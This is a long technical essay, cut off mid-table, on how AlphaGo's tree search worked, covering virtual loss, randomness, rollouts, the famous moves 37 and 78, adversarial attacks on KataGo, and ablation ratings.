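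AlphaGo ran many simulations at once on a single shared tree and never waited for a network. On one machine it used 40 search threads (streams of work that run at the same time), 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Two of the GPUs ran the policy network and six ran the value network. When a simulation reached a position that needed a value estimate, the thread queued the position for the GPUs and went straight on to the rollout. The rollout's result went back up the tree as soon as the game ended, and the value estimate followed separately when it was ready. Each move therefore had two averages, one for rollouts and one for value estimates, which the program combined using λ to get Q.

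When AlphaGo added a position to its search tree, it needed priors immediately to choose among the replies, before the policy network had finished evaluating the position. It took temporary priors from the tree policy, a simpler pattern-based model that resembled the rollout policy but used more features. It replaced them when the policy network's output was ready.

A second difficulty is that the selection formula always picks the same move when given the same statistics, so 40 threads that start down the tree together will all reach the same position. AlphaGo addressed this with virtual losses, which Rémi Coulom had suggested years earlier. As a thread passes through a move, the program records three lost rollouts there. This lowers the move's average and raises its visit count, so the next thread is more likely to choose a different move. When the rollout finishes, the program removes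 the three fake losses and enters the real result.

Virtual losses have less effect on a move that already has many rollouts. Consider a move with six wins and four losses in rollouts, an average of +0.20. Three virtual losses lower the average to −0.08, so another thread will probably avoid the move. A move with 600 wins and 400 losses also averages +0.20, but three more losses barely change the average. Many threads can therefore keep exploring a clearly good move, while spreading out over moves whose value is still uncertain.

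Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik (2008), in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured how much virtual loss helps, using Mango on a 13 × 13 board. Without virtual loss, sixteen threads sharing one tree played as well as a single thread with 3.3 times the thinking time. Virtual loss raised this to 8.5 times. With four threads, it raised the figure only from 3.0 to 3.6.

Chaslot and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which each thread builds its own tree and the program adds up the visits at the end. With 16 threads, it improved play as much as 14.9 times the thinking time would have, well ahead of the shared tree. The advantage disappeared in a smaller test on the 9 × 9 board, and Chaslot and colleagues suspected that it came partly from Mango's search getting stuck on inferior moves, which separate trees make less likely. Silver and colleagues don't say why AlphaGo used a shared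 tree instead. One likely reason is that its neural networks took a lot of computation. Separate trees would contain many of the same positions, and the networks would have to evaluate them again for each tree unless the trees shared the evaluations. Mango used no neural network, so repeated positions took it much less computation.

*An Analysis of Virtual Loss in Parallel MCTS* (2017) found that virtual loss made parallel search perform worse on a problem from high-energy physics. A fake loss steers threads away from the move that currently looks best, which wastes effort when there is little to gain from looking elsewhere.

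On the same machine, at two seconds per move, increasing AlphaGo's search threads from one to 40 raised its rating from 2,203 to 2,890 Elo.

The version that played Fan Hui spread the work over many machines. One master computer held the entire tree and only walked down it and updated it. It sent positions to other machines, which played the rollouts on CPUs and ran the networks on GPUs, and it added the results to the tree as they came back.

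Later programs got even more from virtual loss because they sent positions to the networks in batches. GPUs work much faster when they process 8 or 16 positions together, and virtual loss lets the search collect that many different positions before any answers come back. Modern Descartes' *A Deep Dive into Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), an essay by a developer of MiniGo, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, estimates the total gain at about 50 times. Roughly a factor of eight comes from batching, four from spreading the work over four TPUs, and two from letting the CPU and the network chips work at the same time. The 2016 AlphaGo didn't get the gain from batching because it sent positions to the GPUs one at a time to keep the delay for each answer short.

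DeepMind gave up some accuracy in AlphaGo's policy network to make it faster. A Go position can be rotated and reflected in eight equivalent ways, and averaging the network's outputs over all eight makes its predictions more accurate. Silver and colleagues report that a larger network, with 256 filters per layer, predicted 57.0% of human moves with this averaging and 55.9% with a single pass. But the eight passes took 55 milliseconds instead of 7, and a version of AlphaGo that used them won only 5% of its games against the standard program. The match version used one randomly chosen orientation per evaluation, and the search averaged the results.

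### Fewer positions than Deep Blue

Deep Blue, by contrast, was built to search quickly. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 specialized chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. In the 1997 match against Kasparov, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. This let it look about 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and much further in some forcing lines.

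Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, and the hardware figures make this plausible. At 4.8 milliseconds per position, 176 GPUs can process about 37,000 positions per second, roughly 3,400 times fewer than Deep Blue. Each evaluation by AlphaGo's networks took far more computation than one by Deep Blue's chips.

The comparison leaves out the rollouts, though. At 1,000 rollouts per second each and 150 moves per rollout, 1,202 CPUs would have gone through about 180 million positions per second, more than Deep Blue's average. AlphaGo used only the final result of each rollout, so it didn't evaluate those positions, but it did have to compute a move in every one. "Thousands of times fewer" is therefore fair as a count of the positions AlphaGo evaluated, but misleading as a measure of how much computing it did.

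Deep Blue searched every line of play to a minimum depth before it looked further at the interesting ones, because Campbell and colleagues wanted "insurance" against simple errors. AlphaGo had no such minimum, so it could miss a strong reply that had a tiny prior.

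## Which parts of the search were random

AlphaGo chose moves at random in its rollouts, but a fixed rule picked every move in its tree. People often call the whole search random, partly because of the name Monte Carlo tree search. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, an essay on machine creativity, write that AlphaGo and its successors find good moves by "randomly sampling many paths (in a guided way)", which describes only the rollouts.

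| Part of the search | What the program does | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | follows the move with the highest score | no |
| Network evaluation | runs the network on one of eight rotations and reflections of the board | only the choice of orientation |
| Rollout | draws each move according to the fast policy's probabilities | yes |
| Backup | adds the result to the averages along the path | no |
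| Final choice | plays the most-visited move | no |
| Parallel threads | read and update one tree in whatever order they finish | no random draws, but unpredictable timing |

The table follows the version of AlphaGo described in the 2016 paper. The version that beat Lee Sedol was similar to it in most ways, according to the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Inside the tree, AlphaGo never drew a move from the prior, but used it as a weight in the selection formula. Some of the confusion arises because the prior is a probability, and programs usually draw from probabilities. Silver and colleagues also write of "sampling actions" with the policy network in their 2016 paper, and Jang explains the prior as the odds of sampling a move in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview.

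This matters most for moves with tiny priors. In the example with three moves, a strong move with a prior of 0.001 got its first visit only after about 3,200 simulations. A program that drew moves from the prior would have had a 95% chance of trying it within 3,000 simulations. But it would also have kept giving the move about one simulation in a thousand, no matter how well the move did.

### Seeds and threads

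Computers usually make random numbers with a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed formula that turns one number into the next without an obvious pattern. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, repeating after 16 steps. Real generators take far longer to repeat.

To draw a move, the program scales the output of a random number generator to a fraction between 0 and 1. If three moves have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, a fraction below 0.67 selects the first move, a fraction between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third.

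A random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If AlphaGo had run on one thread, waited for each network evaluation, and stopped after a fixed number of simulations, a fixed seed would have reproduced every rollout, board orientation and visit count, as well as the final move.

With 40 threads, fixing the random seed isn't enough to reproduce a search. If two threads pass through a position in the opposite order in the next run, the virtual losses push them towards different moves, and the runs diverge. The network outputs also arrive at slightly different times, which changes when real priors replace the temporary ones and when the program adds new positions. Each thread could still draw the same random numbers, but it would use them in different positions.

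The randomness rarely matters when one move is clearly best, because nearly every run will give that move the most visits. When two moves are almost equal, a second run might choose the other one.

### What the random draws are for

The fast policy draws its moves at random, so rollouts from the same position produce different games, and the share of wins is an estimate of how often that position leads to a win. If the policy always played its most probable move, every rollout from that position would be the same game, and 100 rollouts would give no more information than one.

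Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let *p* be the share of games the fast policy would win from a position in the long run. A single result has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, and its square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and *p*:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In an even position the win probability *p* is 0.5, so the standard error of an estimate from *n* rollouts is 1/(2√n). This is 0.5 for one rollout, 0.05 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many rollouts make the estimate only ten times as precise. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, these errors double.

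Comparing two moves is harder than evaluating one, because both averages are noisy. If one move wins 52% of its rollouts and another wins 50%, each needs about 5,000 rollouts before the gap is twice its standard error. This calculation assumes all the rollouts start from the same position. In AlphaGo's search, the rollouts under a move start from many positions, and the mix changes as the tree grows, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the noise.

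### The error that more rollouts leave in place

The standard error measures how far the average of the rollouts is likely to be from *p*, the win rate when the fast policy plays both sides, but that policy plays badly. Silver and colleagues separate two approximations in MCTS. The average of the simulations approximates how the position would turn out under the program's own simulated play, and that play approximates perfect play. More rollouts from the same position improve only the first approximation.

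Suppose Black has a won position but must answer three threats, each with only one correct reply. If the fast policy finds each reply 80% of the time, Black wins 0.8³, or about 51%, of the rollouts. After 10,000 rollouts, the estimate is 0.512, give or take 0.005. The true value is 1, so the estimate is precise but almost 0.5 too low. Growing the tree to include the threats can fix this, because the selection rule then steers Black towards the correct replies.

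The 2016 paper compared the value network with averages of 100 rollouts, using four rollout policies that ranged from uniformly random moves to the self-play policy. With 100 games, sampling noise adds at most 0.01 to the mean squared error, which is small on the chart's scale of 0.10 to 0.50. The visible differences between the rollout policies must therefore come almost entirely from how they played.

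In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) used rollouts to choose backgammon moves with three simple neural-network players. The rollouts made all three much stronger, in some cases cutting the average loss per decision by a factor of four or more, but the results still depended on the underlying player. With one of the weaker networks, the rollout player was about as accurate as Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon at its shallowest search setting, which lost 0.0120 points per decision. With the strongest network, it was about as accurate as TD-Gammon searching one step deeper, which lost 0.0084.

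Rollouts by a weak player can still help because the program only needs to rank the moves. A mistake that lowers every move's average by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, and if the two sides make similarly bad mistakes, the mistakes cancel in the average. Better rollout moves still help in practice. According to *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015), Go programs became stronger when their rollouts favored moves that fit local patterns over uniformly random ones.

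The value network has no sampling noise, so it returns the same number every time for a given position in a given orientation. Running it again repeats any error. If it misevaluates a fight, it will probably make the same error in many positions further down the tree, and averaging its values for those positions won't help much until the search reaches positions where the fight is settled.

AlphaGo gives equal weight to the value network's estimate and the rollout estimate. This halves the rollout noise, so 100 rollouts add a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.05. When the value network and the fast policy err in opposite directions, averaging also cancels part of their systematic errors.

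The random board orientation also reduces systematic error. A trained network gives slightly different values to the eight orientations of a position, although a perfect one would value them all the same. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues explain that choosing an orientation at random averages the evaluation "over different biases". Positions near each other in the tree get different orientations, so some of the errors cancel out in a move's average value. The priors benefit less because AlphaGo ran the policy network only once on each position. The priors for the current position therefore came from a single orientation throughout the search.

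### AlphaGo Zero without rollouts

AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts and evaluated each new position with the neural network alone (DeepMind, 2017). Its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, still used them. Jang's own program also omits them, and Jang calls them "totally unnecessary" in hindsight, but acknowledges that they tied the evaluations to real game results, especially near the end of a game.

AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts, so the only randomness left in its match search came from the board orientation and the timing of the threads. A Monte Carlo method averages random samples, but AlphaGo Zero averaged network outputs for positions chosen by a fixed rule, so the term "Monte Carlo" no longer described most of what the search did. AlphaZero also dropped the random orientations, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original.

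So little randomness is a problem in training. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and in each round a single version of the network played 25,000 of them. If the search always played its most-visited move, many of those games would be nearly identical, and the network would learn little from them. DeepMind therefore added randomness to self-play in two ways.

For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose its move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. If three moves had 27, 17 and 56 visits, it played them with probabilities of 27%, 17% and 56%. From move 31 on, it played the most-visited move.

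The program also added random noise to the priors at the root throughout the game:

prior = 0.75 × network's probability + 0.25 × noise

The noise is a set of random numbers, one per move, that add up to 1. DeepMind drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate such sets, with its parameter set to 0.03, which concentrates the noise on a few moves. An empty board has 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). In a typical draw, about six of them get more than 5% of the noise each, and most get almost none.

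If a move has a network probability of 0.001 and receives 8% of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.02. In the example with three moves, the strong move with the low prior would then get its first visit after roughly 50 simulations instead of 3,200. If a boosted move turns out to be bad, its low average value soon stops it from getting many more visits. Silver and colleagues explain that the noise means every move may be tried, but the search can still overrule bad ones.

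This exploration slows training, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), because the program learns its evaluations from games in which the noise has weakened the play. Drawing moves at random only in the opening also limits how many different late-game positions it sees.

Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant, uses randomness differently. As *MiniZero* (2023) describes it, the program adds a random number to the policy network's score for each root move and keeps the moves with the highest totals. In effect, it draws a handful of different moves at random, favoring likelier ones. The program divides the simulations among them, drops the weaker ones in stages and plays the last one left. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that AlphaZero's ordinary search isn't guaranteed to improve on its network when there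 are few simulations, which motivated the variant. Budd and Scarfe's phrase fits this variant better than it fits AlphaGo, because the search starts from a random sample of moves.

Programs sometimes need randomness in matches too. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that AlphaZero slightly randomized its opening moves against a chess program with a fixed opening book. This avoided repeated games, but AlphaZero lost more often.

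### Sampling from a language model

Developers adjust how random a language model's draws are with the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. The scores of 2, 1 and 0 that gave 67%, 24% and 9% in the earlier example give 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 2.

When a language model draws a token at random, that token becomes part of the output. An unlikely token therefore stays in the text, and the model computes every later token from text that includes it. AlphaGo discards the moves drawn in its rollouts and keeps only the average of the results, so an unlikely move affects one result among many.

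A token with a probability of 9% comes up in about 9% of draws, but how often AlphaGo plays a move with a prior of 9% depends on the search. It plays the move in nearly every run if the search finds it clearly best, and in almost none if the search finds it clearly worse.

The Go programs most like a language model are those that sample the move they play from a set of probabilities. The self-play policy did this when it played without search. AlphaGo Zero did it for the first 30 moves of its training games, but its probabilities came from 1,600 simulations per move instead of a single run of the network.

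At a temperature of zero, the program running a language model always picks the most probable token. This removes the random draw but adds no lookahead, like a Go program that always plays the move its policy network gives the highest probability. Even then, a model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt, because the GPUs may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

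## The Lee Sedol match: moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million. Before the match, Lee expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, according to NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). He had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, but they were a poor guide because DeepMind had spent five more months improving the program. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, later gave a talk with a chart showing that the new version was three to four handicap stones stronger than the old one. A listener's notes on the talk are in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover.

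The game collection *AlphaGo*, hosted by the Dutch research institute CWI, lists the five games:

| Game | Date | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

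Every game ended in a resignation. AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 and Lee's 78th in game 4 became famous. DeepMind's policy network gave each move about the same tiny probability.

### Move 37

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. The opponent gets territory along the side, and the player who makes the shoulder hit gets influence over the center. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, which seemed to give Lee more territory in exchange for the same influence. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, by the Go school Go Magic, says the move looked like the opposite of what a shoulder hit is for. Later in the game, the stone connected distant parts of the board and supported several weak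 groups.

Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the AlphaGo team, recalls in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that the team thought so too.

After the match, Google wrote that, based on its data, move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The figure is the prior that the imitation policy gave the move, so "human" here means a strong amateur on the KGS server. DeepMind can't have counted it from game records, since the position after 36 moves had almost certainly never occurred before.

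A good imitation network gives many moves a probability near 1 in 10,000. A player choosing at random among the 325 empty points would have picked move 37 about 30 times as often as that, but the network gives almost all of its probability to a few favorites. If its top ten moves got 94%, in line with the top-ten accuracy of Maddison and colleagues' network, the remaining 315 would get about 2 in 10,000 each on average. Move 37 was therefore among the hundreds of moves that AlphaGo's network predicted humans would ignore, and it was unusual for AlphaGo to choose one of those.

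### How long the search would take to try it

The selection rule gives a rough answer to how much a prior of 1 in 10,000 holds a move back. Suppose that all the moves explored so far have the same average evaluation, *q*. The search then divides its visits in proportion to the priors, and with the paper's constant of 5 each explored move has a score of about q + 5/√N, where N is the number of simulations so far. An untried move with prior P has a score of 5 × P × √N, if its average counts as 0 until there is a result. (AlphaGo Zero used 0. The 2016 paper starts all the totals at zero and doesn't spell out the average.) The search first tries the move when the two scores are equal:

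5 × P × √N = q + 5/√N

If the position is even, *q* is 0 and the equation reduces to N = 1/P, or 10,000 simulations. If Black is ahead, the explored moves look better than an untried one, so the search runs more simulations before trying it.

The prior of an unlikely move depends heavily on how AlphaGo applied its temperature constant of 0.67. With a typical set of favored moves, a prior of 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 1 in 1,300 if AlphaGo used the constant to soften the priors, and fall to about 1 in 500,000 if it used the constant to sharpen them.

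| Average of the explored moves | Prior unchanged | Prior softened | Prior sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50% win chance) | 10,000 | 1,300 | 500,000 |
| +0.1 (55%) | 58,000 | 2,600 | 100 million |
| +0.2 (60%) | 180,000 | 5,000 | 400 million |

The table gives the number of simulations before the first visit to move 37. With its 1,202 CPUs, the machine that beat Fan Hui could run at most 1.2 million simulations per second. A machine of that size would reach move 37 in well under a second in the first two columns. In the last column, where Black is slightly ahead, it would need more than 80 seconds. AlphaGo usually took about a minute per move, according to a chart that a user cites in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016). The fact that AlphaGo played move 37 is therefore evidence that the constant softened the priors, but the evidence is weak because the constants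 may have changed between October and March, and DeepMind may have quoted the prior after the adjustment.

One visit isn't enough to judge the move, though. Suppose the value network rates the position after move 37 at +0.1 and the single rollout from it ends in a loss. The move's average is then −0.45. If the other moves average 0, the search won't return to it for about 60,000 simulations with the softened prior, or 3.3 million with the original one. If the rollout ends in a win, the average is +0.55 and the search returns at once. So early bad luck can delay a move with a low prior by a few seconds, but it is unlikely to keep the search away for a whole minute if the evaluations really are good.

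### Search or intuition

There is some truth to the claim that search, rather than intuition, found move 37. Without search, the imitation policy would almost never have chosen the move, and the search promoted it over moves with priors thousands of times higher.

The search could come to prefer move 37 despite its low prior, a learned estimate of how likely a human was to play it, only because the value network and the rollouts rated the move highly. The value network estimates who will win from a position without looking ahead, which is about as close to intuition as anything in the program. If it had rated the move as poorly as the commentators first did, the same search would probably have tried the move, got poor results and turned to other moves.

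Search also shaped the value network during training. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, the value network for the Lee match was trained on fast games that the full program, including search, had played against itself, and DeepMind repeated this step several times. The network's evaluation of fifth-line shoulder hits may therefore have come partly from earlier searches.

To separate these contributions, DeepMind could have run the value network once on the position after each legal move and checked where move 37 ranked. It could also have repeated the search with rollouts only, then with the value network only, and counted how many simulations each version needed to switch to move 37. Google's post and Antonoglou's interview describe no such test. They give the move's prior and the team's first reaction, but not its visit count, its average value, or the point at which it overtook the favorite.

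Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive and a display of "incredible foresight", because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. AlphaGo probably favored the move because positions with a stone like this one tended to end in wins in its self-play games. It is unlikely to have calculated a hundred moves ahead, since no search tree covers that distance in the middle of a Go game, and the rollouts that do reach the end are played by a weak policy. The American Go E-Journal reported after the game that, according to Hassabis, AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midway point, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

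Later analysis supports move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, an open-source program that learned mostly by playing itself and is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. This is good evidence that the move was sound, but weaker evidence that it won the game. KataGo's analysis also isn't fully independent, since its design descends from AlphaGo's.

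### Move 78

Lee had already lost the match by game 4. His plan for that game, according to the American Go E-Journal, was to take territory early, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework, and then invade it. He had tried something similar since game 2 without success. AlphaGo, playing Black, built its framework across the top and center and led by roughly ten points, in Go Magic's estimate. Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two opposing stones one space apart. It created several threats at once against stones that had looked safe.

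AlphaGo's reply to move 78, at move 79, was a mistake, but its estimated chance of winning stayed high for several more moves. Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo only came to that realisation around move 87. He then explained, NPR reports, that by "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo chose moves 81, 83 and 85 while that estimate was still far too high. It never recovered and resigned after move 180.

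Google puts the probability of move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37. But move 78 was the opponent's reply, and an error in the prior is more dangerous there than for AlphaGo's own moves. If the imitation policy gave a strong reply a very low probability, the search could leave it almost unexamined and overrate Black's chances in the positions leading up to it.

The arithmetic differs slightly from that for move 37 because White was behind. If White's explored replies average −0.4 (a 30% win chance) and an untried reply counts as 0, the untried ones look attractive, and the search would try every legal reply once, including the wedge, within the first several hundred visits to the position. If White wins only 30% of rollouts, the rollout after the wedge will probably end in a loss. If it does, and the value network also rates the resulting position at −0.4 for White, the wedge averages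 −0.7. With a softened prior, the wedge would get its second visit after about 30,000 simulations through the position before it, and with the original prior after about 1.5 million. The position just before the wedge might get that many visits while AlphaGo was choosing move 77. Positions several moves further down the tree get only a small fraction of the total, so the search had little chance to find the problem during the earlier turns, when Black could still have avoided the whole line.

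This explains how AlphaGo could fail to anticipate the wedge, but it explains move 79 less well, because the wedge's prior no longer mattered once Lee had played it. A user in the 2016 thread suggested that AlphaGo may have had little saved analysis to reuse, because its tree contained so few simulations of a move it didn't expect. Another user replied that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79, and that a longer search was unlikely to have helped, since the estimate stayed wrong until move 87. The second argument is stronger, because AlphaGo searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85 and its estimate still didn't reflect the damage. The same user's chart shows AlphaGo taking longer over move 87, which fits the program's rule of extending the search when the most-visited move and the move with the best average differ.

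Something in the evaluation must also have been wrong. In the talk recorded in the *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* thread, Huang listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The first was a horizon effect, meaning that the refutation of Black's play lay deeper than the search could reach. The second was a weakness in the value network, which might have seen too few similar positions in training. The two can easily occur together, since a search needs less depth when the evaluation detects trouble early. Huang also said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly.

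A steady win estimate doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaGo has made a mistake. In game 5, AlphaGo played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed its own group, and observers wondered whether it had blundered again. In the official commentary, *Game 5*, Fan checked the program's data and found that its win rate had barely moved. The estimate was 56% at move 26, above 70% after move 68, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes the game as close until the very end, with commentators going back and forth about who was ahead. The game could be close while the estimate was high because AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, and a small lead late in the game can make a win nearly certain. The estimates in games 4 and 5 looked much the same in the first few moves after each shock, but they were wrong in game 4 and right in game 5.

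### Did the wedge work?

Move 78 apparently didn't work against the best reply. According to a user in the forum thread *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zer* (2018), the Korean professional Kim Myungwan found that Black should have answered at L10, directly below the wedge, instead of at K10, where AlphaGo played. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. Go Magic says the same of modern programs.

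Lee won with move 78 even though it should have lost. That doesn't make it a bad choice, because he was behind and quiet moves would have lost slowly. A contributor to the 2018 thread argues that Lee may have sensed from the earlier games how AlphaGo played, and picked a move likely to draw a bad response.

A user in that thread also tested Leela Zero, an open-source program that copied AlphaGo Zero's method and learned without any human games. The user ran it against itself from the position and found that its first replies to the wedge were the same as AlphaGo's. Another contributor understood that it didn't find L10 either. This is informal evidence about one early version of one program, but if it is right, imitating humans can't be the whole reason for AlphaGo's error, because a network trained without human games made it too.

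After the match, Antonoglou says, the team built a benchmark of AlphaGo's blind spots and tried several ways to remove them. Scaling up the existing approach worked best, with a deeper network that shared one body between the policy and the value, more training data, and better self-play. He adds that by the time of AlphaZero there were no such "hallucinations" any more. That may be true of the positions in DeepMind's benchmark, but it turned out to be false of Go programs of this type in general.

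### Attacks on stronger programs

A benchmark made from known mistakes can't reveal unknown ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for unknown mistakes by training a second program to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and rewarded the attacker for winning. Like KataGo, the attacker used a tree search, but on KataGo's turns it predicted the reply with KataGo's own policy network, so it could steer towards positions where KataGo in particular would make mistakes. It trained first against weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

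*Analysing KataGo* (2024), a study of the program's errors, describes an early attacker that won over 99% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, when the computer rules used in the test still counted stones that human players would have treated as dead. Many Go players considered this a technicality.

It is much harder to say that about the other attack, which wins on the board. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small living group with a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a few simple moves but plays elsewhere, usually until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo running enough search to be far stronger than any human. The site *Adversarial policies in Go* has records of 16 games in which KataGo ran 1,600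 simulations per move. The attacker won them all, by 27.5 to 154.5 points. The gap was typically more than 90 points, whereas strong players often win by fewer than five.

The attacker doesn't play Go well, and amateurs beat it easily because they notice that their ring is in danger. Its method is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games on KGS against a bot based on KataGo, with no computer help during play.

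More search helped, but the attacker still won roughly 70% of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, over two thousand times as many as it needs to be superhuman. In some positions, KataGo analyzed a single move with a billion simulations and still failed to find the correct one. This is probably because the value network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, so averaging those ratings doesn't remove the error. The policy network also gives low priors to the moves that would save the ring. The search can correct this only if it follows a long line of moves to the capture, past dozens of turns where both networks steer it toward other moves.

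Attacks of this kind show that a program can beat every human and still be a long way from correct play. They don't show that a person could easily have found the ring trick during a game, since Lee had three games to learn how AlphaGo behaved, while the attacker on the site had 498 million training steps against a fixed opponent. The distance from correct play can be measured precisely in awari, a much smaller board game, because researchers have a database of perfect play for it. *Analysing KataGo* cites a check of the two best awari programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect. They chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

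Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-built positions with rings to its training games. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for several rounds. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network's small sliding filters, which have trouble following a chain of stones all the way round a ring.

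Some of the defended programs could beat the old attackers, but none held up against a new attacker trained to beat it, and the new attackers won most of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on capturing a ring. The networks had evidently learned to handle the particular rings they saw in training, but a slightly different arrangement could still fool them. The transformer also failed, which makes it harder to blame the filters.

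## How much strength came from search, and how much from the networks

Search made programs of this type far stronger in ordinary games, though KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack even with ten million simulations per move. DeepMind measured the effect of search for the 2016 paper by rating versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, and again in 2017 by rating AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

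### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo, at five seconds per move on a single machine. The versions that searched without the policy network got their priors from the simpler tree policy instead.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 2,416 |
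| yes | yes | no | yes | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 1,457 |

The bottom row is a tree search with no neural network, and it rated about 470 points below Crazy Stone, the best commercial program. Without networks, AlphaGo's search was no advance on existing programs. The policy network playing alone, with no lookahead, won 78% of its games against this version but only 8% against Crazy Stone. The search and the policy network each played at amateur level, but the program reached professional strength when DeepMind combined them and added the value network.

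Removing the policy network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 Elo points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. These losses aren't shares of AlphaGo's strength, because what each part contributes depends on which other parts are present. The policy network added 813 points to a search that used both rollouts and the value network, 959 to one that used only rollouts, and 522 to one that used only the value network.

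Removing a part also changed how the program used its hardware. For example, the full version gave the policy network two of the eight GPUs, while the version without a value network gave it all eight. So the 474 points measure what the value network added, minus what the program gained from giving the policy network six more GPUs.

The table also covers λ, the weight of the rollouts, at 0 (value network alone), 1 (rollouts alone) and 0.5 (the equal mix AlphaGo used). The equal mix won 99% of its games against the value network alone and 95% against rollouts alone. The paper gives no ratings for other values, so a different mix might be stronger.

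AlphaGo played better with rollouts alone than with the value network alone, even though one output of the value network was more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts. This is probably partly because it could run many more rollouts than value network evaluations. In five seconds, 40 threads running about 1,000 rollouts per second each can play some 200,000 rollouts, while six GPUs that need about 5 milliseconds per position can evaluate only about 6,000 positions. The rating gap of 239 points also exaggerates the difference. A gap that size implies that the rollout version would win 80% of the games between the two, but it won 61%.

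The networks' speed mattered as much as their quality. Silver and colleagues tested policy networks of different sizes against the one AlphaGo used, which had 192 filters per layer. Without search, a network with 128 filters won only 36% of games. Inside AlphaGo, it won 53%, because it took 2.8 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8, which let the search examine more positions. A network with 256 filters won 67% without search but only 55% inside AlphaGo. The 53% and 55% are close enough to even that the differences may be noise, but larger networks clearly had less of an advantage with search than without it.

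### More hardware

A second tournament, at two seconds per move, varied the hardware:

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
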